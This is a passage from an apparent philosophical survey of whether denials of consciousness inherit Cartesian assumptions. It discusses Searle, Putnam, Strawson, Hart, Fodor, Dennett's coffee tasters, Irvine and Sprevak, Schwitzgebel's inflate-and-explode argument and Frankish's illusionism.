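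Churchland's other objection is more damaging. Searle says that neurons cause consciousness as molecules cause liquidity. But in every such scientific example, the small-scale facts also *constitute* the large-scale one. Removing energy from water causes it to freeze, and the solidity of the ice consists in the way its molecules are then bonded. Searle accepts that neurons cause consciousness but denies that their activity constitutes it. Churchland compared his view to a microwave cookbook's explanation that the molecules in food vibrate, the vibration creates friction, and the friction then creates heat, as though heat were something separate that the moving molecules gave off.

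Searle (2008) replied to critics of this sort in *Why I am not a property dualist*. He says that brain processes cause conscious states and that the brain also realises them, as features of the whole system. He agrees with the property dualist that consciousness cannot be reduced to nothing but neurons firing, but he denies that it is something over and above the brain, because its causal powers are entirely those of the neurons. Property dualists have trouble explaining how an ache can make someone reach for a pill. If the neurons are sufficient to move the arm, then either the ache does nothing or the movement has two complete causes. Searle avoids this problem by saying that there is one causal system, which people can describe at the level of neurons or of experience.

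Whether this succeeds depends on whether the physical facts about a brain settle the facts about its experiences. The physical facts about water do settle whether it is liquid, since its molecules could not move as they do without its being liquid. Searle, however, wrote in 1992 that it is "easy to imagine" a being with brain states like ours and no pains, and Sosa takes him to hold that brain states might have occurred without the consciousness they actually produce. If so, the physical facts don't settle the facts about experience, which is what property dualists believe. Searle could reasonably reply that imagining such a being doesn't make it possible, but he would then lose his argument for irreducibility, which relies on the similar consideration that a complete description of the neurons would leave out the feeling.

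In *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?*, Dallas Willard asks what "physical" still means for Searle. Apparently a mental state is physical because it is a natural feature of a living animal and helps to explain what the animal does. Willard observes that Descartes himself insisted that mental states have this explanatory role. Calling them physical also doesn't explain how something without mass or motion affects things that have them. Edward Feser, who defends a form of dualism that he takes from Aristotle and Aquinas, agrees partly with Searle and partly with his critics: "Searle's arguments are correct, and they do entail dualism."

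Searle's critics seem to have the stronger case, because he hasn't shown how consciousness can be nothing over and above the brain if a full account of the brain leaves it out. But his criticism of other philosophers does not depend on his own theory. A philosopher can reject the opposition between mental and physical and then treat pain as Churchland recommends, as a state that may turn out to be a brain state, just as light turned out to be an electromagnetic wave. She would be a reductive realist, and Searle has given her a good reason not to become an eliminativist.

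### Putnam's "Cartesianism cum materialism"

Hilary Putnam, who had done most to replace the identity theory in the 1960s, made his own version of the charge in his Dewey Lectures, published in 1994 as "Sense, Nonsense, and the Senses". He called the view he opposed "Cartesianism cum materialism", and he was thinking mainly of perception. Since the seventeenth century, he argued, philosophers had supposed that a person who looks at a tree is directly aware only of an inner impression of it. Dualists took these impressions to be immaterial. Many later materialists called them qualia and identified them with brain processes, but still placed them between the mind and the world. Putnam thought materialists should give up this intermediary. In his view, a person who sees a tree is aware of the tree, and her experience is her way of being in touch with it, not an object that she inspects.

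The phrase fits the opponents of eliminativism better than the eliminativists people sometimes quote it against. Smart and Place had already denied that there are inner coloured images to look at, and Place called belief in them "the phenomenological fallacy". An eliminativist who denies qualia does not posit an inner screen made of neurons. The materialist Putnam describes is a realist who says that qualia exist and are brain processes, so on this point Putnam's complaint resembles the one Dennett and Frankish make about believers in qualia. It applies to eliminativists only if they reject the impressions but still describe people as cut off from the world behind inner representations of it.

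Searle and Putnam also differ on what materialists inherit from dualism. Searle thinks it is a pair of mutually exclusive words, and Putnam thinks it is a picture of what perceiving is. Unlike Galen Strawson, neither blames the materialist's idea of matter.

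## Strawson's argument that deniers share Descartes's view of matter

Galen Strawson thinks eliminativists took a belief about matter from Descartes. He made this charge for general readers in *The Consciousness Deniers* (The New York Review of Books, 2018), where he calls the denial of consciousness the silliest claim anyone has ever made. He gives the detailed argument in his academic papers. In *Real materialism* (2002), he writes that eliminativism demonstrates "the grip of the very thing that it seeks to reject: dualist thinking".

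### The steps of the argument

Strawson (2019), in *A hundred years of consciousness*, sets out the reasoning he attributes to eliminativists. Its core is:

1. Conscious experience can't possibly be physical.
2. Everything that exists is natural.
3. Everything natural is physical.
4. So conscious experience doesn't exist.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Strawson is a materialist, so he accepts 2 and 3. But he thinks everyone knows for certain that experience exists, simply by having it, so he rejects 1, the incompatibility premise. Someone who kept 1 and shared his certainty about experience would have to conclude that physics is false. Strawson sees no need for that, because he thinks nobody has a good reason to believe 1.

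Strawson thinks people deny consciousness because they assume they know enough about matter to be sure that it couldn't be conscious. Seventeenth-century mechanists held that matter consists of tiny particles of various shapes that bump into one another and hook together. It seemed obvious that nothing made of such particles could feel anything. Hume complained in 1739 that the Cartesians thought they were "perfectly acquainted with the essence of matter". As Strawson explains, they assumed both that their theory was right as far as it went and that it left nothing out, and the second assumption led them to rule out conscious matter.

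Strawson finds the same assumption in the American philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1994 that the physical nature of ordinary matter under mild conditions is "very well understood". He finds it odd that materialists hold this assumption, since Democritus in antiquity, and Thomas Hobbes and Margaret Cavendish in Descartes's own century, were materialists who took experience to be physical. Strawson even doubts that Descartes was sure of the assumption. He thinks Descartes privately recognised that he hadn't ruled out the Dutch philosopher Regius's suggestion that the mind might be a mode of a bodily substance. In *Real Naturalism*, Strawson calls it a fierce irony that people who revile Descartes are more certain on this point than Descartes was.

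Strawson counts as deniers both behaviourists and functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, though some of them reject that label. They reply that reducing a thing to something else does not deny that it exists, since chemists who reduce chemical processes to physical ones still believe in chemical processes. Strawson answers with the example of a theory that consciousness is really just pizza. Pizza exists, so the theory formally allows that consciousness exists, but anyone who held it would plainly be denying consciousness. He admits that this begs the question against the behaviourist, but says that doing so is sometimes necessary.

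### What physics leaves out

Strawson supports his claim about matter with an idea that Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington both published in the late 1920s. Physicists describe the world in numbers and equations, which give the quantities and relations of things but not their nature. Strawson calls this "the silence of physics".

Electric charge is a good example. Coulomb's law gives the force between two small charged objects:

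F = kq₁q₂/r²

Here q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between them, and k is a fixed number. Suppose two small balls each carry a millionth of a coulomb of charge and hang one metre apart. The law gives a force of about 0.009 newtons, a little less than the weight of one gram. Halving the distance makes the force four times as great. The balls push apart if their charges have the same sign and pull together if the signs are opposite.

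A physicist who knows this law can predict what charged objects will do to one another. If asked what charge *is*, she can say that it is whatever makes objects attract and repel like this, that it comes in fixed units and that the total never changes. Her answers are true, but they only describe how charge behaves and how much of it there is. Mass is similar. By F = ma, a given push accelerates a two-kilogram object half as much as a one-kilogram object, so mass is whatever makes things harder to accelerate. Nobody can work out from either equation what in an object makes it behave that way.

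Eddington illustrated the point with Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". He wrote that physicists can tell us so little about what electrons are in themselves that they might as well say eight slithy toves gyre and gimble in oxygen and seven in nitrogen. The statement would still be scientific because the numbers let a chemist tell the two gases apart and predict what they do.

In *Real materialism* Strawson makes a hesitant exception for space. Three coordinates can represent three-dimensional space, but the same mathematics would fit the moods of a creature whose only emotions were love, anger and despair. People who understand what distance is seem to know something that the mathematics leaves out. If so, they partly grasp the nature of distance, the r in Coulomb's law, but not the nature of charge, which the q's stand for.

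A critic might say that charge is nothing more than what it does, so physicists leave nothing out. Strawson replies that a pattern of relations on its own is as abstract as a number, and that something concrete must have the pattern. This seems right, but it establishes less than he needs, because whatever has the pattern could be quite unlike experience, or have no nature that would interest anyone.

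Russell and Eddington thought people know more than the structure of matter in one case, their own experience. If materialism is true, a person's experience is part of her brain, so having it teaches her what some of the brain's matter is like in itself, which no instrument could reveal to her. Eddington argued that nothing scientists know about atoms makes it strange that atoms could make up a thinking thing. He thought it "rather silly" to suppose that the unknown nature of atoms is inconsistent with thought and then to wonder where thought comes from. Strawson therefore thinks that materialists who find it incredible that a brain could feel are relying on a picture of matter that they did not get from physics. He gives the British philosopher Colin McGinn's phrase "soggy grey matter" as an example. Physicists describe the same brain as fields and energy, which Strawson thinks seem less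 unlike consciousness. He concedes that this only removes a source of puzzlement and doesn't explain how the brain and consciousness are connected.

### Hart's version: a forced choice

The American theologian David Bentley Hart makes a related charge against Dennett in "The Illusionist", a 2017 review in *The New Atlantis*. Hart argues that the problem of consciousness began when Descartes tried to fit the mind into a universe that he otherwise regarded as a mindless machine. Philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition had thought that nature was full of purposes and itself something like a mind, so minds were not out of place in it. The founders of modern science excluded purposes and felt qualities from nature and left them, in Hart's phrase, in "the custody of the immaterial soul". When later thinkers dropped the soul, they had nowhere to put the qualities, so they called them illusions.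 Hart thinks that Dennett never questions this history and is content with the "stark choice" between Cartesian dualism and thoroughgoing mechanism, both of which Hart finds absurd.

Hart and Strawson agree that Dennett inherited his idea of matter, but Strawson thinks materialists can stop assuming that matter excludes experience. Hart thinks they can't, because he holds that consciousness "really is irreconcilable with a coherent metaphysical naturalism". He praises Dennett for seeing this when other reductionists don't. Hart therefore accepts a form of the incompatibility premise, and he objects that Dennett gave up consciousness when he should have given up naturalism.

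Hart's history may explain why Dennett thought his options were the only ones, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. The founders of modern science got good results when they stopped looking for purposes in falling stones, and Hart would have to show that they were wrong to extend the method to minds. His best argument is that people have to use their own experience and reasoning to arrive at any scientific theory, so they can't have better grounds for the theory than for the experience. Drawing on Russell, Strawson similarly says that there is no reason to prefer the way a brain appears to a neurophysiologist over the way it appears to the person whose brain it is.

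### Do eliminativists argue from what they know about matter?

Strawson's diagnosis fits some of the people he names better than others. The philosopher Brian Farrell wrote in 1950 that "experience" resembles an occult notion like "witchcraft" in a community that is adopting Western ways, and that people who absorbed the relevant sciences might discard it. He was predicting that the notion would become useless, which doesn't require a view about the essence of matter. Feyerabend argued from what ordinary mental words mean, and Rorty from how people might come to talk. Their arguments may be bad, but they don't start from a claim to know what matter is.

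Lewis did claim to know a good deal about matter, but he didn't think he was denying anything. He regarded himself as an identity theorist. Strawson says he wasn't one, because Lewis described the "friends of qualia" as the main opponents of the identity theory. Someone who says that two apparently different things are the same thing must accept that both exist, and in Strawson's view Lewis left out the qualia. But if Lewis meant "qualia" in the strong sense, he could reject them and still believe in pains.

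Dennett replied to Strawson's essay in The New York Review of Books in April 2018. He said he does not deny consciousness, and he rejected Strawson's claim that Dennett's view implies nobody has ever suffered. He defended his position as a matter of method. People who watch a magician saw a lady in half, he argued, should exhaust the mundane explanations before considering backwards time travel or real magic. Biologists found ordinary explanations for reproduction, metabolism, growth and self-repair, which had once seemed baffling. Dennett allowed that scientists may have to overthrow current science to explain consciousness, but he wrote that they should first check whether people have inflated their own sense of its magic. He called this "the pragmatic policy of naturalism, nothing more".

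Someone can follow this policy without assuming that matter couldn't be conscious. Dennett allows that current science may turn out to be inadequate, which he could not say if he claimed to know the essence of matter. So the reason he gives here does not commit him to what Strawson calls Descartes's mistake.

Strawson gave a good reply to the comparison with biology years earlier, in *Realistic Monism* (2006). He asks the reader to imagine a machine that builds an exact copy of a child, atom by atom. Biologists could use existing physics and chemistry to explain in detail how the copy grows, digests and heals, but not to explain its experience. Life apart from experience reduces to physics and chemistry, so the success of biology is no evidence that experience will too. Dennett would say that this is how a problem looks before anyone has solved it. But Strawson adds that people in the seventeenth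 and eighteenth centuries already found experience puzzling in a way they did not find life puzzling. Many were happy to regard animals as machines in every respect except that animals felt things.

Dennett also wrote things that fit the charge more closely. In his rejoinder, Strawson quotes a 2007 paper in which Dennett says, "If materialism is true, there are no real seemings." To infer this, Dennett must assume that a real seeming couldn't be material. Similarly, Tartaglia summarizes Frankish's central message as "if physicalism is true, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion". Both are versions of the incompatibility premise.

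But a person can believe the premise because of her view of matter or because of her view of experience. Someone who says that no physical object could be a ghost is relying on what "ghost" means, not on any special knowledge of physical objects. Dennett could say the same about "real seemings", if he uses the phrase for something over and above all the judgements and reactions in a person's brain. His premise would then follow from a definition, and the question would be whether the definition is fair. Strawson is in a weak position to call it unfair, because he agrees that felt qualities are ineffable, private and intrinsic, in what he takes to be plain senses of those words. By "private", for instance, he means that one person can see that another is in great pain but can't know exactly what it is like for her. He doesn't think that this stops felt qualities from being physical.

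Frankish relies partly on the gap between any account of the brain and the feel of an experience. On this point, the absence of experience from physical descriptions helps Strawson. If physicists describe only structure, then anyone who starts from their descriptions should expect a gap, whether or not experience is physical. Physics has no terms for experience, but this does not mean that experience would break physical laws. This other explanation of the gap weakens Frankish's argument from simplicity.

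His argument about beliefs is harder for Strawson to answer. If physical causes fully explain why people say they have qualia, then what they say is not evidence for anything non-physical. Strawson can reply that experience is one of those physical causes, since on his view the active brain consists at least partly of experience. But on Russell's picture, physicists can predict everything a brain does, including what its owner says, from its structure alone. A brain with the same structure but an inner nature that involved no feeling would produce the same words for the same reasons. If the inner nature of matter makes no difference to what people say about it, their saying that they feel things is poor evidence of what that nature is. Strawson can deny that such a brain is possible, and he does say that nobody can show that zombies are possible. But he mainly relies on the claim that people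 know about their experience by having it, without needing evidence.

### Does ignorance support realism?

If nobody knows the inner nature of matter, nobody can say whether it includes or excludes experience. Russell concluded in 1948 only that physics doesn't show whether the physical world differs in character from the world of mind.

So Strawson uses our ignorance of matter to defend his view against an objection, while his positive case rests on two other claims, that experience certainly exists and that everything is physical. He doesn't argue for the second. In *Panpsychism?* (Strawson 2006), a long reply to his critics, he explains that his arguments are conditional. They are meant to show people who already call themselves physicalists what else they must accept.

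The meaning of "physical" therefore matters. Strawson treats it as a word like "iron" or "water", which people can use to pick out a kind of stuff while being very wrong about its nature. He points to tables, chairs and experiences and says the physical is whatever general kind they all belong to. He admits this makes the word nearly empty, because everything concrete then counts as physical. He has offered to call his view "experiential-and-non-experiential ?-ism" if people prefer. When the philosopher Philip Goff defined materialism in a way that made it contradictory, Strawson (2021) replied in *Oh you materialist!* that this discredited the definition, because materialism may be false but is certainly not incoherent.

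Many materialists mean something stronger, that physicists could in principle describe everything there is. Strawson calls this view "physicSalism". He agrees that if it were true there would be no experience, since he thinks no description in the terms of physics could capture what an experience is like. An eliminativist who holds this view therefore agrees with Strawson that it rules out experience, but Strawson thinks the view is false.

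The belief that physics could be complete resembles the Cartesian assumption that the mechanists' theory left nothing out. However, Descartes thought he could see the essence of matter clearly, whereas a modern materialist can treat the completeness of physics as a bet based on its record so far. Strawson thinks everyone has already learned enough to give up that bet, merely by having experiences.

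### "The having is the knowing"

Strawson says that people know what an experience is like by having it, without needing to examine it or form a belief about it: "The having is the knowing." In *Real materialism* he allows that they can make mistakes about their experiences, even about how those experiences feel, and he thinks that an experience has neural features that the person having it knows nothing about. But he claims that people are still acquainted with part of an experience's real nature.

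Dennett replied that it would be strange to learn the essential nature of something by undergoing it. Cancer patients may think they know something fundamental about their cancer because it is theirs. They do know how it seems to them, which is important, but that knowledge can't compete with an oncologist's research. Dennett thought people's beliefs about their experience feel like direct knowledge because they come without effort or noticeable analysis. How the brain produces these beliefs is a difficult empirical question, and he accused Strawson of hiding it behind "sheer bluster".

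Strawson would say that the comparison fails because a tumour has a nature hidden behind its symptoms, whereas a pain is just as it seems. He argues that even an illusion of pain would be a pain, and a later section examines this claim. If he is right, Dennett's patient knows nothing essential about the tumour but a great deal about the ache. But he and Dennett disagree about whether pains are like this, so neither can use his own view of pain to persuade the other.

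In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) attacks the link between the two halves of Strawson's slogan. He distinguishes an experience from the subject's awareness of it and knowledge of what it's like, and he argues that realism about phenomenal consciousness is incoherent. An everyday case shows why someone might separate having an experience from knowing what it's like. A woman reading in her kitchen notices the hum of the refrigerator only when it stops. It is natural to say she had been hearing it all along, but less natural to say she had known what it was like. Strawson could consistently reply that she was acquainted with the hum without having formed a belief about it, but this makes acquaintance less useful to him. If acquaintance is just having the experience, it isn't yet a reason she could give for saying that the experience exists. Once she believes that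 it exists, she has made a judgement that could be wrong.

The slogan also echoes Descartes, who held that the mind is better known than the body. Strawson holds that people know the nature of their experience directly but know matter only through its structure. His contrast goes further than Descartes's, because Descartes at least thought he knew what matter was. Strawson therefore rejects Descartes's doctrine about matter but keeps most of his doctrine about self-knowledge. Dennett rejects the doctrine about self-knowledge but sometimes reasons as though he accepted the one about matter. Strawson wouldn't object to this description, since he calls Descartes the hero of his reply to his critics and thinks Descartes was right about self-knowledge. But coming from Descartes doesn't discredit a belief, and eliminativists can make the same point in defense of any belief they share with him.

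### Panpsychism and Fodor's response

In *Realistic Monism*, Strawson argues that if experience is physical, then matter arranged as it is in a brain is experience. Most people suppose that the ultimate constituents of matter, such as electrons, have no experience, so they must say that experience emerges when enough of these constituents come together in the right way.

Strawson thinks Searle's comparison with liquidity fails. Anyone who understands how water molecules slide past one another can see why many of them together make a liquid. The explanation uses the same kinds of notions throughout, such as shape, size and motion. Strawson argues that there is no such explanation of how things without feeling could combine to make a feeling. He compares it to making something with length out of things that have none. If nothing in the nature of the parts explained why experience emerged, he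 says, each case would be a miracle. So at least some of the ultimate constituents of matter must already involve experience. Since he doubts that these constituents are of radically different kinds, he concludes that they all do. This is panpsychism, although Strawson does not think that stones and tables are subjects of experience.

Strawson's argument includes a concession that weakens his charge. He writes that the intuition that drives people to dualism, and to eliminativism, is "correct in holding that you can't get experiential phenomena" from the non-experiential features of matter. So he agrees with eliminativists that if matter is what most people take it to be, nothing physical has experiences. He differs from them in what he is willing to believe about matter. An eliminativist need not claim to know that electrons have no experience. She can say that electrons are less likely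 to have experience than people are to be wrong about the nature of their own minds. Strawson would answer that nobody has any evidence that matter is without experience, so she is the one making an extra assumption, and that nothing could be more certain than that people feel things. The dispute then returns to whether having an experience is a way of knowing about it.

In *Headaches have themselves*, a review of the book built around Strawson's paper, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor finds all of Strawson's starting points plausible and worth following: the certainty of consciousness, the claim that everything is made of the same sort of stuff, and the impossibility of unexplained emergence. But he sees problems with where they lead. Strawson holds that every experience must have a subject, and if protons have experiences, it is hard to say what in a proton could be the subject. Strawson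 is inclined to say that the experience is its own subject, and so, in Fodor's words, "headaches have themselves". This also makes it hard to say that Fodor would have been happier if his headache had gone away, because that assumes that he and the headache are different things.

Even then, Fodor wasn't sure that Strawson had explained human consciousness. When two people each have an experience, there is no third experience made up of theirs, so it is unclear how the experiences of the particles in Fodor's head could add up to his. Fodor notes that Strawson raises most of these objections himself. Strawson answers that common sense about objects and their properties may have to change, and that some of this may be beyond human understanding.

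Fodor suggested giving up less, by dropping the principle that emergence must have an explanation. Scientists explain laws about liquids by laws about molecules, and those by laws about atoms, but eventually they reach basic laws that nothing explains. Fodor thought it might be a basic law that when neurons come together in a certain way, there is a subject of consciousness. If Strawson calls that a miracle, Fodor replies, then every basic law is a miracle. Fodor's suggestion requires giving up the idea, central to the scientific outlook, that all the basic laws are about the smallest things. He didn't insist that the suggestion was true, and it would not comfort many materialists, because a world where the laws of physics leave consciousness unsettled and a further law has to add it is very like the one that property dualists describe.

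## Does the denial depend on a loaded definition of consciousness?

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects to how eliminativists define consciousness, whereas Strawson objects to their idea of matter. Schwitzgebel thinks they include a dubious property in the definition, such as being non-physical or being impossible to get wrong, and then conclude that nothing fits it. If he is right, eliminativists' beliefs about matter may be sound, and their mistake is to adopt a description of experience that many people who believe in experience never accepted.

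### How to deny that something exists

Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, gives a pattern for denying that something exists:

1. Anything that is an X must have feature A.
2. Nothing has feature A.
3. So there are no Xs.

The pattern works for ghosts. A ghost must be immaterial, so if nothing is immaterial, there are no ghosts. It also works for witches, at least on some medieval conceptions. If a witch must have magical powers and nobody has them, there were never any witches, although the women the courts condemned were real.

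The same form of argument fails for heroes. Suppose someone argues that real heroes must be morally flawless and nobody is flawless, so there are no real heroes. The second premise is true, but the first is false. If a woman learns that the firefighter who saved her cheats on his taxes, she can give up her theory that heroes are flawless and still think he is a hero. Schwitzgebel also borrows an example from the philosopher Eddy Nahmias, in which a sixteenth-century astronomer announces that Copernicus has proved that the Earth doesn't exist, because the Earth is by definition the motionless centre of the universe. Some scholarly definitions did include this, and most people found it very hard to believe that the Earth moved. But they concluded that they had been wrong about the Earth, not that it didn't exist.

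Schwitzgebel calls the faulty version an inflate-and-explode argument, because it refutes only an inflated conception of the thing. The example of the Earth shows that one can't detect inflation just by looking up a definition. A better test is to ask what believers would say if they learned that nothing has the feature. Even this isn't conclusive, since people sometimes keep a word while changing what they mean by it.

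### Dennett's coffee tasters

Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, made the best-known denial of this kind. The verb comes from a joke dictionary, in which to "quine" something is to deny resolutely that it exists or matters, although it does. Dennett introduced qualia as the ways things seem to people, such as the look of a glass of milk at sunset. He then said that philosophers had traditionally taken qualia to be ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly known. He granted that conscious experience is real and has properties, but denied that any of its properties are special in these ways.

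In Dennett's main example, two men named Chase and Sanborn taste coffee for Maxwell House to make sure that the flavour stays the same from year to year. After six years, Chase confesses that he no longer enjoys the work. He says the coffee tastes just as it did when he arrived, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn has stopped liking the coffee too, but he says it no longer tastes the same to him, and he still thinks the old taste is the best in coffee. Since the other tasters detect no change, he concludes that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or another part of his perceptual machinery.

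In terms of qualia, Chase thinks that his quale has stayed the same and his attitude to it has changed, while Sanborn thinks the reverse. Either man could be wrong. Chase's quale may have changed too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standards may have changed without his realizing it, like someone who finds the desks in his old classroom smaller than he remembers because he has grown. Or each man's quale and standards may both have changed a little.

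Tests can help in extreme cases. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he sipped a few minutes earlier, nobody should trust his memory of a taste from six years ago. But a taster's behaviour depends on both his quale and his reaction to it, so a tester can't tell a small change in one from a small change in the other. Chase can't either, because his judgement from memory that today's taste matches the old one also depends on both. He can be confident that he used to like the coffee and now doesn't, but beyond that he is guessing, much as a person who feels feverish is guessing at his temperature. So if qualia are separate from people's reactions to them, people don't know their own qualia directly.

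Chase could avoid this result by listening to his wife, who tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. Dennett supports her with the example of beer, which people call an acquired taste, as though drinkers came to like the flavour of their first sip. An experienced drinker may reply that nobody could like that flavour. If beer had kept tasting to him as it did at first, he would have stopped drinking it, and if the first sip had tasted as the latest one does, he would have had nothing to acquire. If he is right, liking the taste is part of the taste, so the quale depends on its relation to the drinker's likes and dislikes and isn't intrinsic.

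A quale therefore can't be both independent of Chase's reactions and directly known to him. Dennett thinks most people have never decided which of these they had in mind. He imagines taking a pill that is supposed to make him like cauliflower without changing its taste. He likes cauliflower afterwards, but he can't tell from his experience whether the pill changed the taste or only his attitude to it.

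This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that qualia have all four features, but it is weaker against a realist who gives one of them up. She may say that tastes are intrinsic and that people are bad at comparing them across the years. Dennett expects her to add that she at least knows how it is with her right now. He replies that this knowledge is empty if she can learn nothing from it about cases like Chase's, and he compares her to Wittgenstein's man who claims to know how tall he is and proves it by laying his hand on top of his head. But her knowledge isn't that empty, because while she drinks she can tell that the coffee is both bitter and hot, and that the bitterness is not the heat. Nor does confusion about Chase's case show that he had no experience of taste. People may disagree about whether a river that has slowly changed its course is still the same river without doubting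 that the river exists.

Dennett was less dogmatic about this than his conclusion suggests. In a note he says the choice between eliminating a troublesome item and identifying it with something physical is often a matter of tactics. A biologist could call DNA *élan vital*, but the phrase has such a bad history that this would be foolish, and Dennett thought the same of "qualia".

A modest realist could also accept what Dennett offered in place of ineffable qualities. He recalled a spy trick in which two agents identify each other by fitting together the halves of a torn Jell-O box. Nobody could describe the torn edge in enough detail to reproduce it, but the other half fits it. He thought a person's senses similarly respond to far more detail than she can put into words. Training can also change what resists description. An open guitar string may sound like one simple, guitarish note. After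 hearing the octave harmonic by itself, a listener can often pick it out when the open string is played again, although it was there all along and had helped her recognise the instrument.

Dennett's critics complained that nobody had to define qualia by the four features. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, for example, defined qualia as the features that make sense experiences resemble and differ from one another qualitatively. Dennett replied that this depends on what "qualitatively" means. His visual experiences resemble one another in their physiology, but Shoemaker excluded such features because people can't introspect them. Some of his visual experiences also make him think about going to bed, a resemblance he can introspect, and it is unclear whether that counts. He suspected that anyone who tried to say what does count would return to private, ineffable, directly known qualities.

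### A denial without the four features

Irvine and Sprevak's argument from memory is a rebuilt version of Dennett's. In it, realists and eliminativists agree on examples, such as the feel of silk, but disagree about whether a felt quality is really present in them.

They adapt another of Dennett's cases. While Lara is asleep, a neurosurgeon operates on her brain. When she wakes, objects she remembers as blue look yellow. Nobody else notices a change, so she concludes that something has happened to her. It seems obvious to her that her qualia have changed. But she would notice the same thing if her qualia were unchanged and the surgeon had altered her memories of past colours.

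Suppose Lara also has complete brain scans from before and after the operation, and a finished neuroscience to interpret them. She will think that her qualia have changed if the surgeon altered only her sensory pathways, and that they haven't if the surgeon altered only her memory. But this assumes that the quale arises after sensation and before memory. If it arises after the brain consults memory, then a change to her memory could have changed the quale. The scans don't show at which stage the quale arises. Her own reports can't settle the matter either, because they are what she is trying to check. Irvine and Sprevak conclude that Lara doesn't know which quale she has, even after such a dramatic change. For this reason they call qualia undetectable and drop them.

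Irvine and Sprevak's own example of the mountain landscape, in which a person seems to tell green from grey at a single moment, gives one reason to doubt this. Another is their conclusion that there is no reason to posit qualia as "independent, sui generis entities", meaning things in a category of their own. A reductive realist doesn't posit such things. If a quale is one of the stages between the eye and the report, neuroscientists can detect it as well as anything else in the brain, and she only has to decide which stage it is. She has to justify her choice, and there may be no sharp answer. But the argument counts only against qualia that are something beyond the processes in Lara's scans. Irvine and Sprevak left the four features out of their definition, but they still refute a kind of quale that reductive realists reject.

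### Inflate and explode

Schwitzgebel finds the faulty pattern in most eliminativist arguments. Feyerabend assumed that mental processes, in the ordinary sense, are non-material. Patricia Churchland suggested in 1983 that the concept of consciousness might fall apart because of its links to false beliefs, such as the belief that people's minds are transparent to them. Jay Garfield, who draws on Buddhist philosophy, denied that people have the infallibility that defenders of phenomenal consciousness assume. Schwitzgebel also includes Dennett, Frankish and the French philosopher François Kammerer. In each case, Schwitzgebel thinks it plausible that nothing has the dubious feature, but denies that consciousness requires it.

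Schwitzgebel partly blames the realists. They use "consciousness" for the stream of experience everybody has, but while explaining the word they make disputable claims about that experience. Thomas Nagel, who made the phrase "what it is like" famous, also held that objective sciences like physics can't fully capture what it is like to be someone. Searle, Block and Chalmers introduced the notion and also denied that functional explanations of it are adequate. If someone says that heroes exist and adds that heroes are flawless, a listener who refutes the second claim may understandably think he has refuted the first. But Schwitzgebel points out that philosophers who share the word "consciousness" disagree about these further claims, so no group can make its own claim part of the word's meaning. He is less sure that the same is true of "qualia".

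Schwitzgebel also conjectures that realists are much more committed to consciousness than to their dubious claims about it, and would go on believing in consciousness if they lost the argument about those claims. There is some evidence for this. In a note, Dennett quotes Shoemaker as saying that he would prefer not to choose between his functionalist account of qualitative similarity and the standard conception of qualia, but would reject the standard conception if he had to choose. Dennett took this as a reluctant step towards his own view, but it fits Schwitzgebel's conjecture better, because Shoemaker was keeping the similarities among experiences and giving up a theory of them. Michael Tye, whom Irvine and Sprevak quote, calls intrinsic, nonrepresentational qualia a philosophical myth, but finds it very difficult to deny that there are qualia in the broad sense.

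The conjecture won't hold for everyone. Tartaglia thinks people conceive of phenomenal red as something no brain state could be, and he has given up phenomenal consciousness partly for that reason. A philosopher's readiness to keep believing in phenomenal consciousness also doesn't prove that anything is left to believe in. Frankish thinks nothing distinctive remains once the dubious claims are gone.

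### Defining consciousness by example

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), Schwitzgebel tried to show that something does remain of consciousness without the loaded definition. He took up a dilemma he found in Frankish. If realists describe consciousness as infallibly known or non-physical, it probably doesn't exist. If they describe it modestly, they seem to be talking about something else, such as a tendency to make certain judgements.

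Schwitzgebel tries to avoid this problem by defining phenomenal consciousness through examples, without a theory. The positive examples include a headache, the taste of a drink, the coloured patterns people see when they press on their closed eyes, the tune of "Happy Birthday" in one's head, sudden fear on the road, and dreams. The negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the intestine, a person's knowledge that six times four is twenty-four when she isn't thinking about it, and a picture flashed and masked so quickly that the subject doesn't see it. Phenomenal consciousness is then the most obvious feature, in terms of everyday psychology, that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

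People learn many words this way. Someone whose language has no word for pink can learn it from cherry blossom, ham and a few shirts, with some reds and pale blues for contrast. She doesn't need a theory of colour to agree that there are pink things, and Schwitzgebel doesn't think realists need a theory of consciousness either. His definition doesn't require that experiences be simple, ineffable, intrinsic, private, directly known or non-physical, and his best guess is that none of these is true of all experiences. He does assume that people will pick up one obvious category from the examples, and that the category isn't empty or a hodgepodge.

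Schwitzgebel adds a "wonderfulness condition", which requires the definition to leave people free to wonder how consciousness is related to the workings of the brain. Such wondering can make sense even if the answer turns out to be simple. For example, a student who has not yet done the algebra may reasonably wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis. It never does, because the expression equals (x − 1)² + 1 and so is never less than 1. Schwitzgebel thinks that people can similarly wonder whether a snail is conscious, even if there is a definite answer that scientists will one day find.

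### Frankish's reply

Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, accepts this definition and thinks it identifies what theorists of consciousness should be explaining. He calls it a neutral explanandum, one that both sides can agree on. Because it is neutral, he doesn't think it counts against his view. Illusionists already accept that headaches and dreams exist, and they can allow that these states share a feature. In their view, that feature is having properties that dispose people to judge that their experiences are phenomenal in some richer sense. Frankish doesn't mind if someone calls this feature "phenomenality", but he expects realists won't want to.

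Schwitzgebel had already objected that this fails the wonderfulness condition. If consciousness is by definition a disposition to make judgements about one's experience, snails presumably don't have it, and nobody needs to wonder whether they do. Frankish can reply by taking the meaning of the word from Schwitzgebel's examples and offering the disposition as a theory of what the examples have in common. People can then wonder about snails as long as they doubt the theory.

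Frankish's main argument is that there is no third option between the rich notion and his own. He first made it in *Qualia* (2007), a guest post on Schwitzgebel's blog, where he distinguishes three notions of qualia. Classic qualia have the special features, diet qualia are only a bare feel, and "zero" qualia are whatever disposes people to judge that they have classic ones. He says he understands the classic and zero notions but not the diet one. In *Quining diet qualia* (2012), he argues that the diet notion has no distinctive content.

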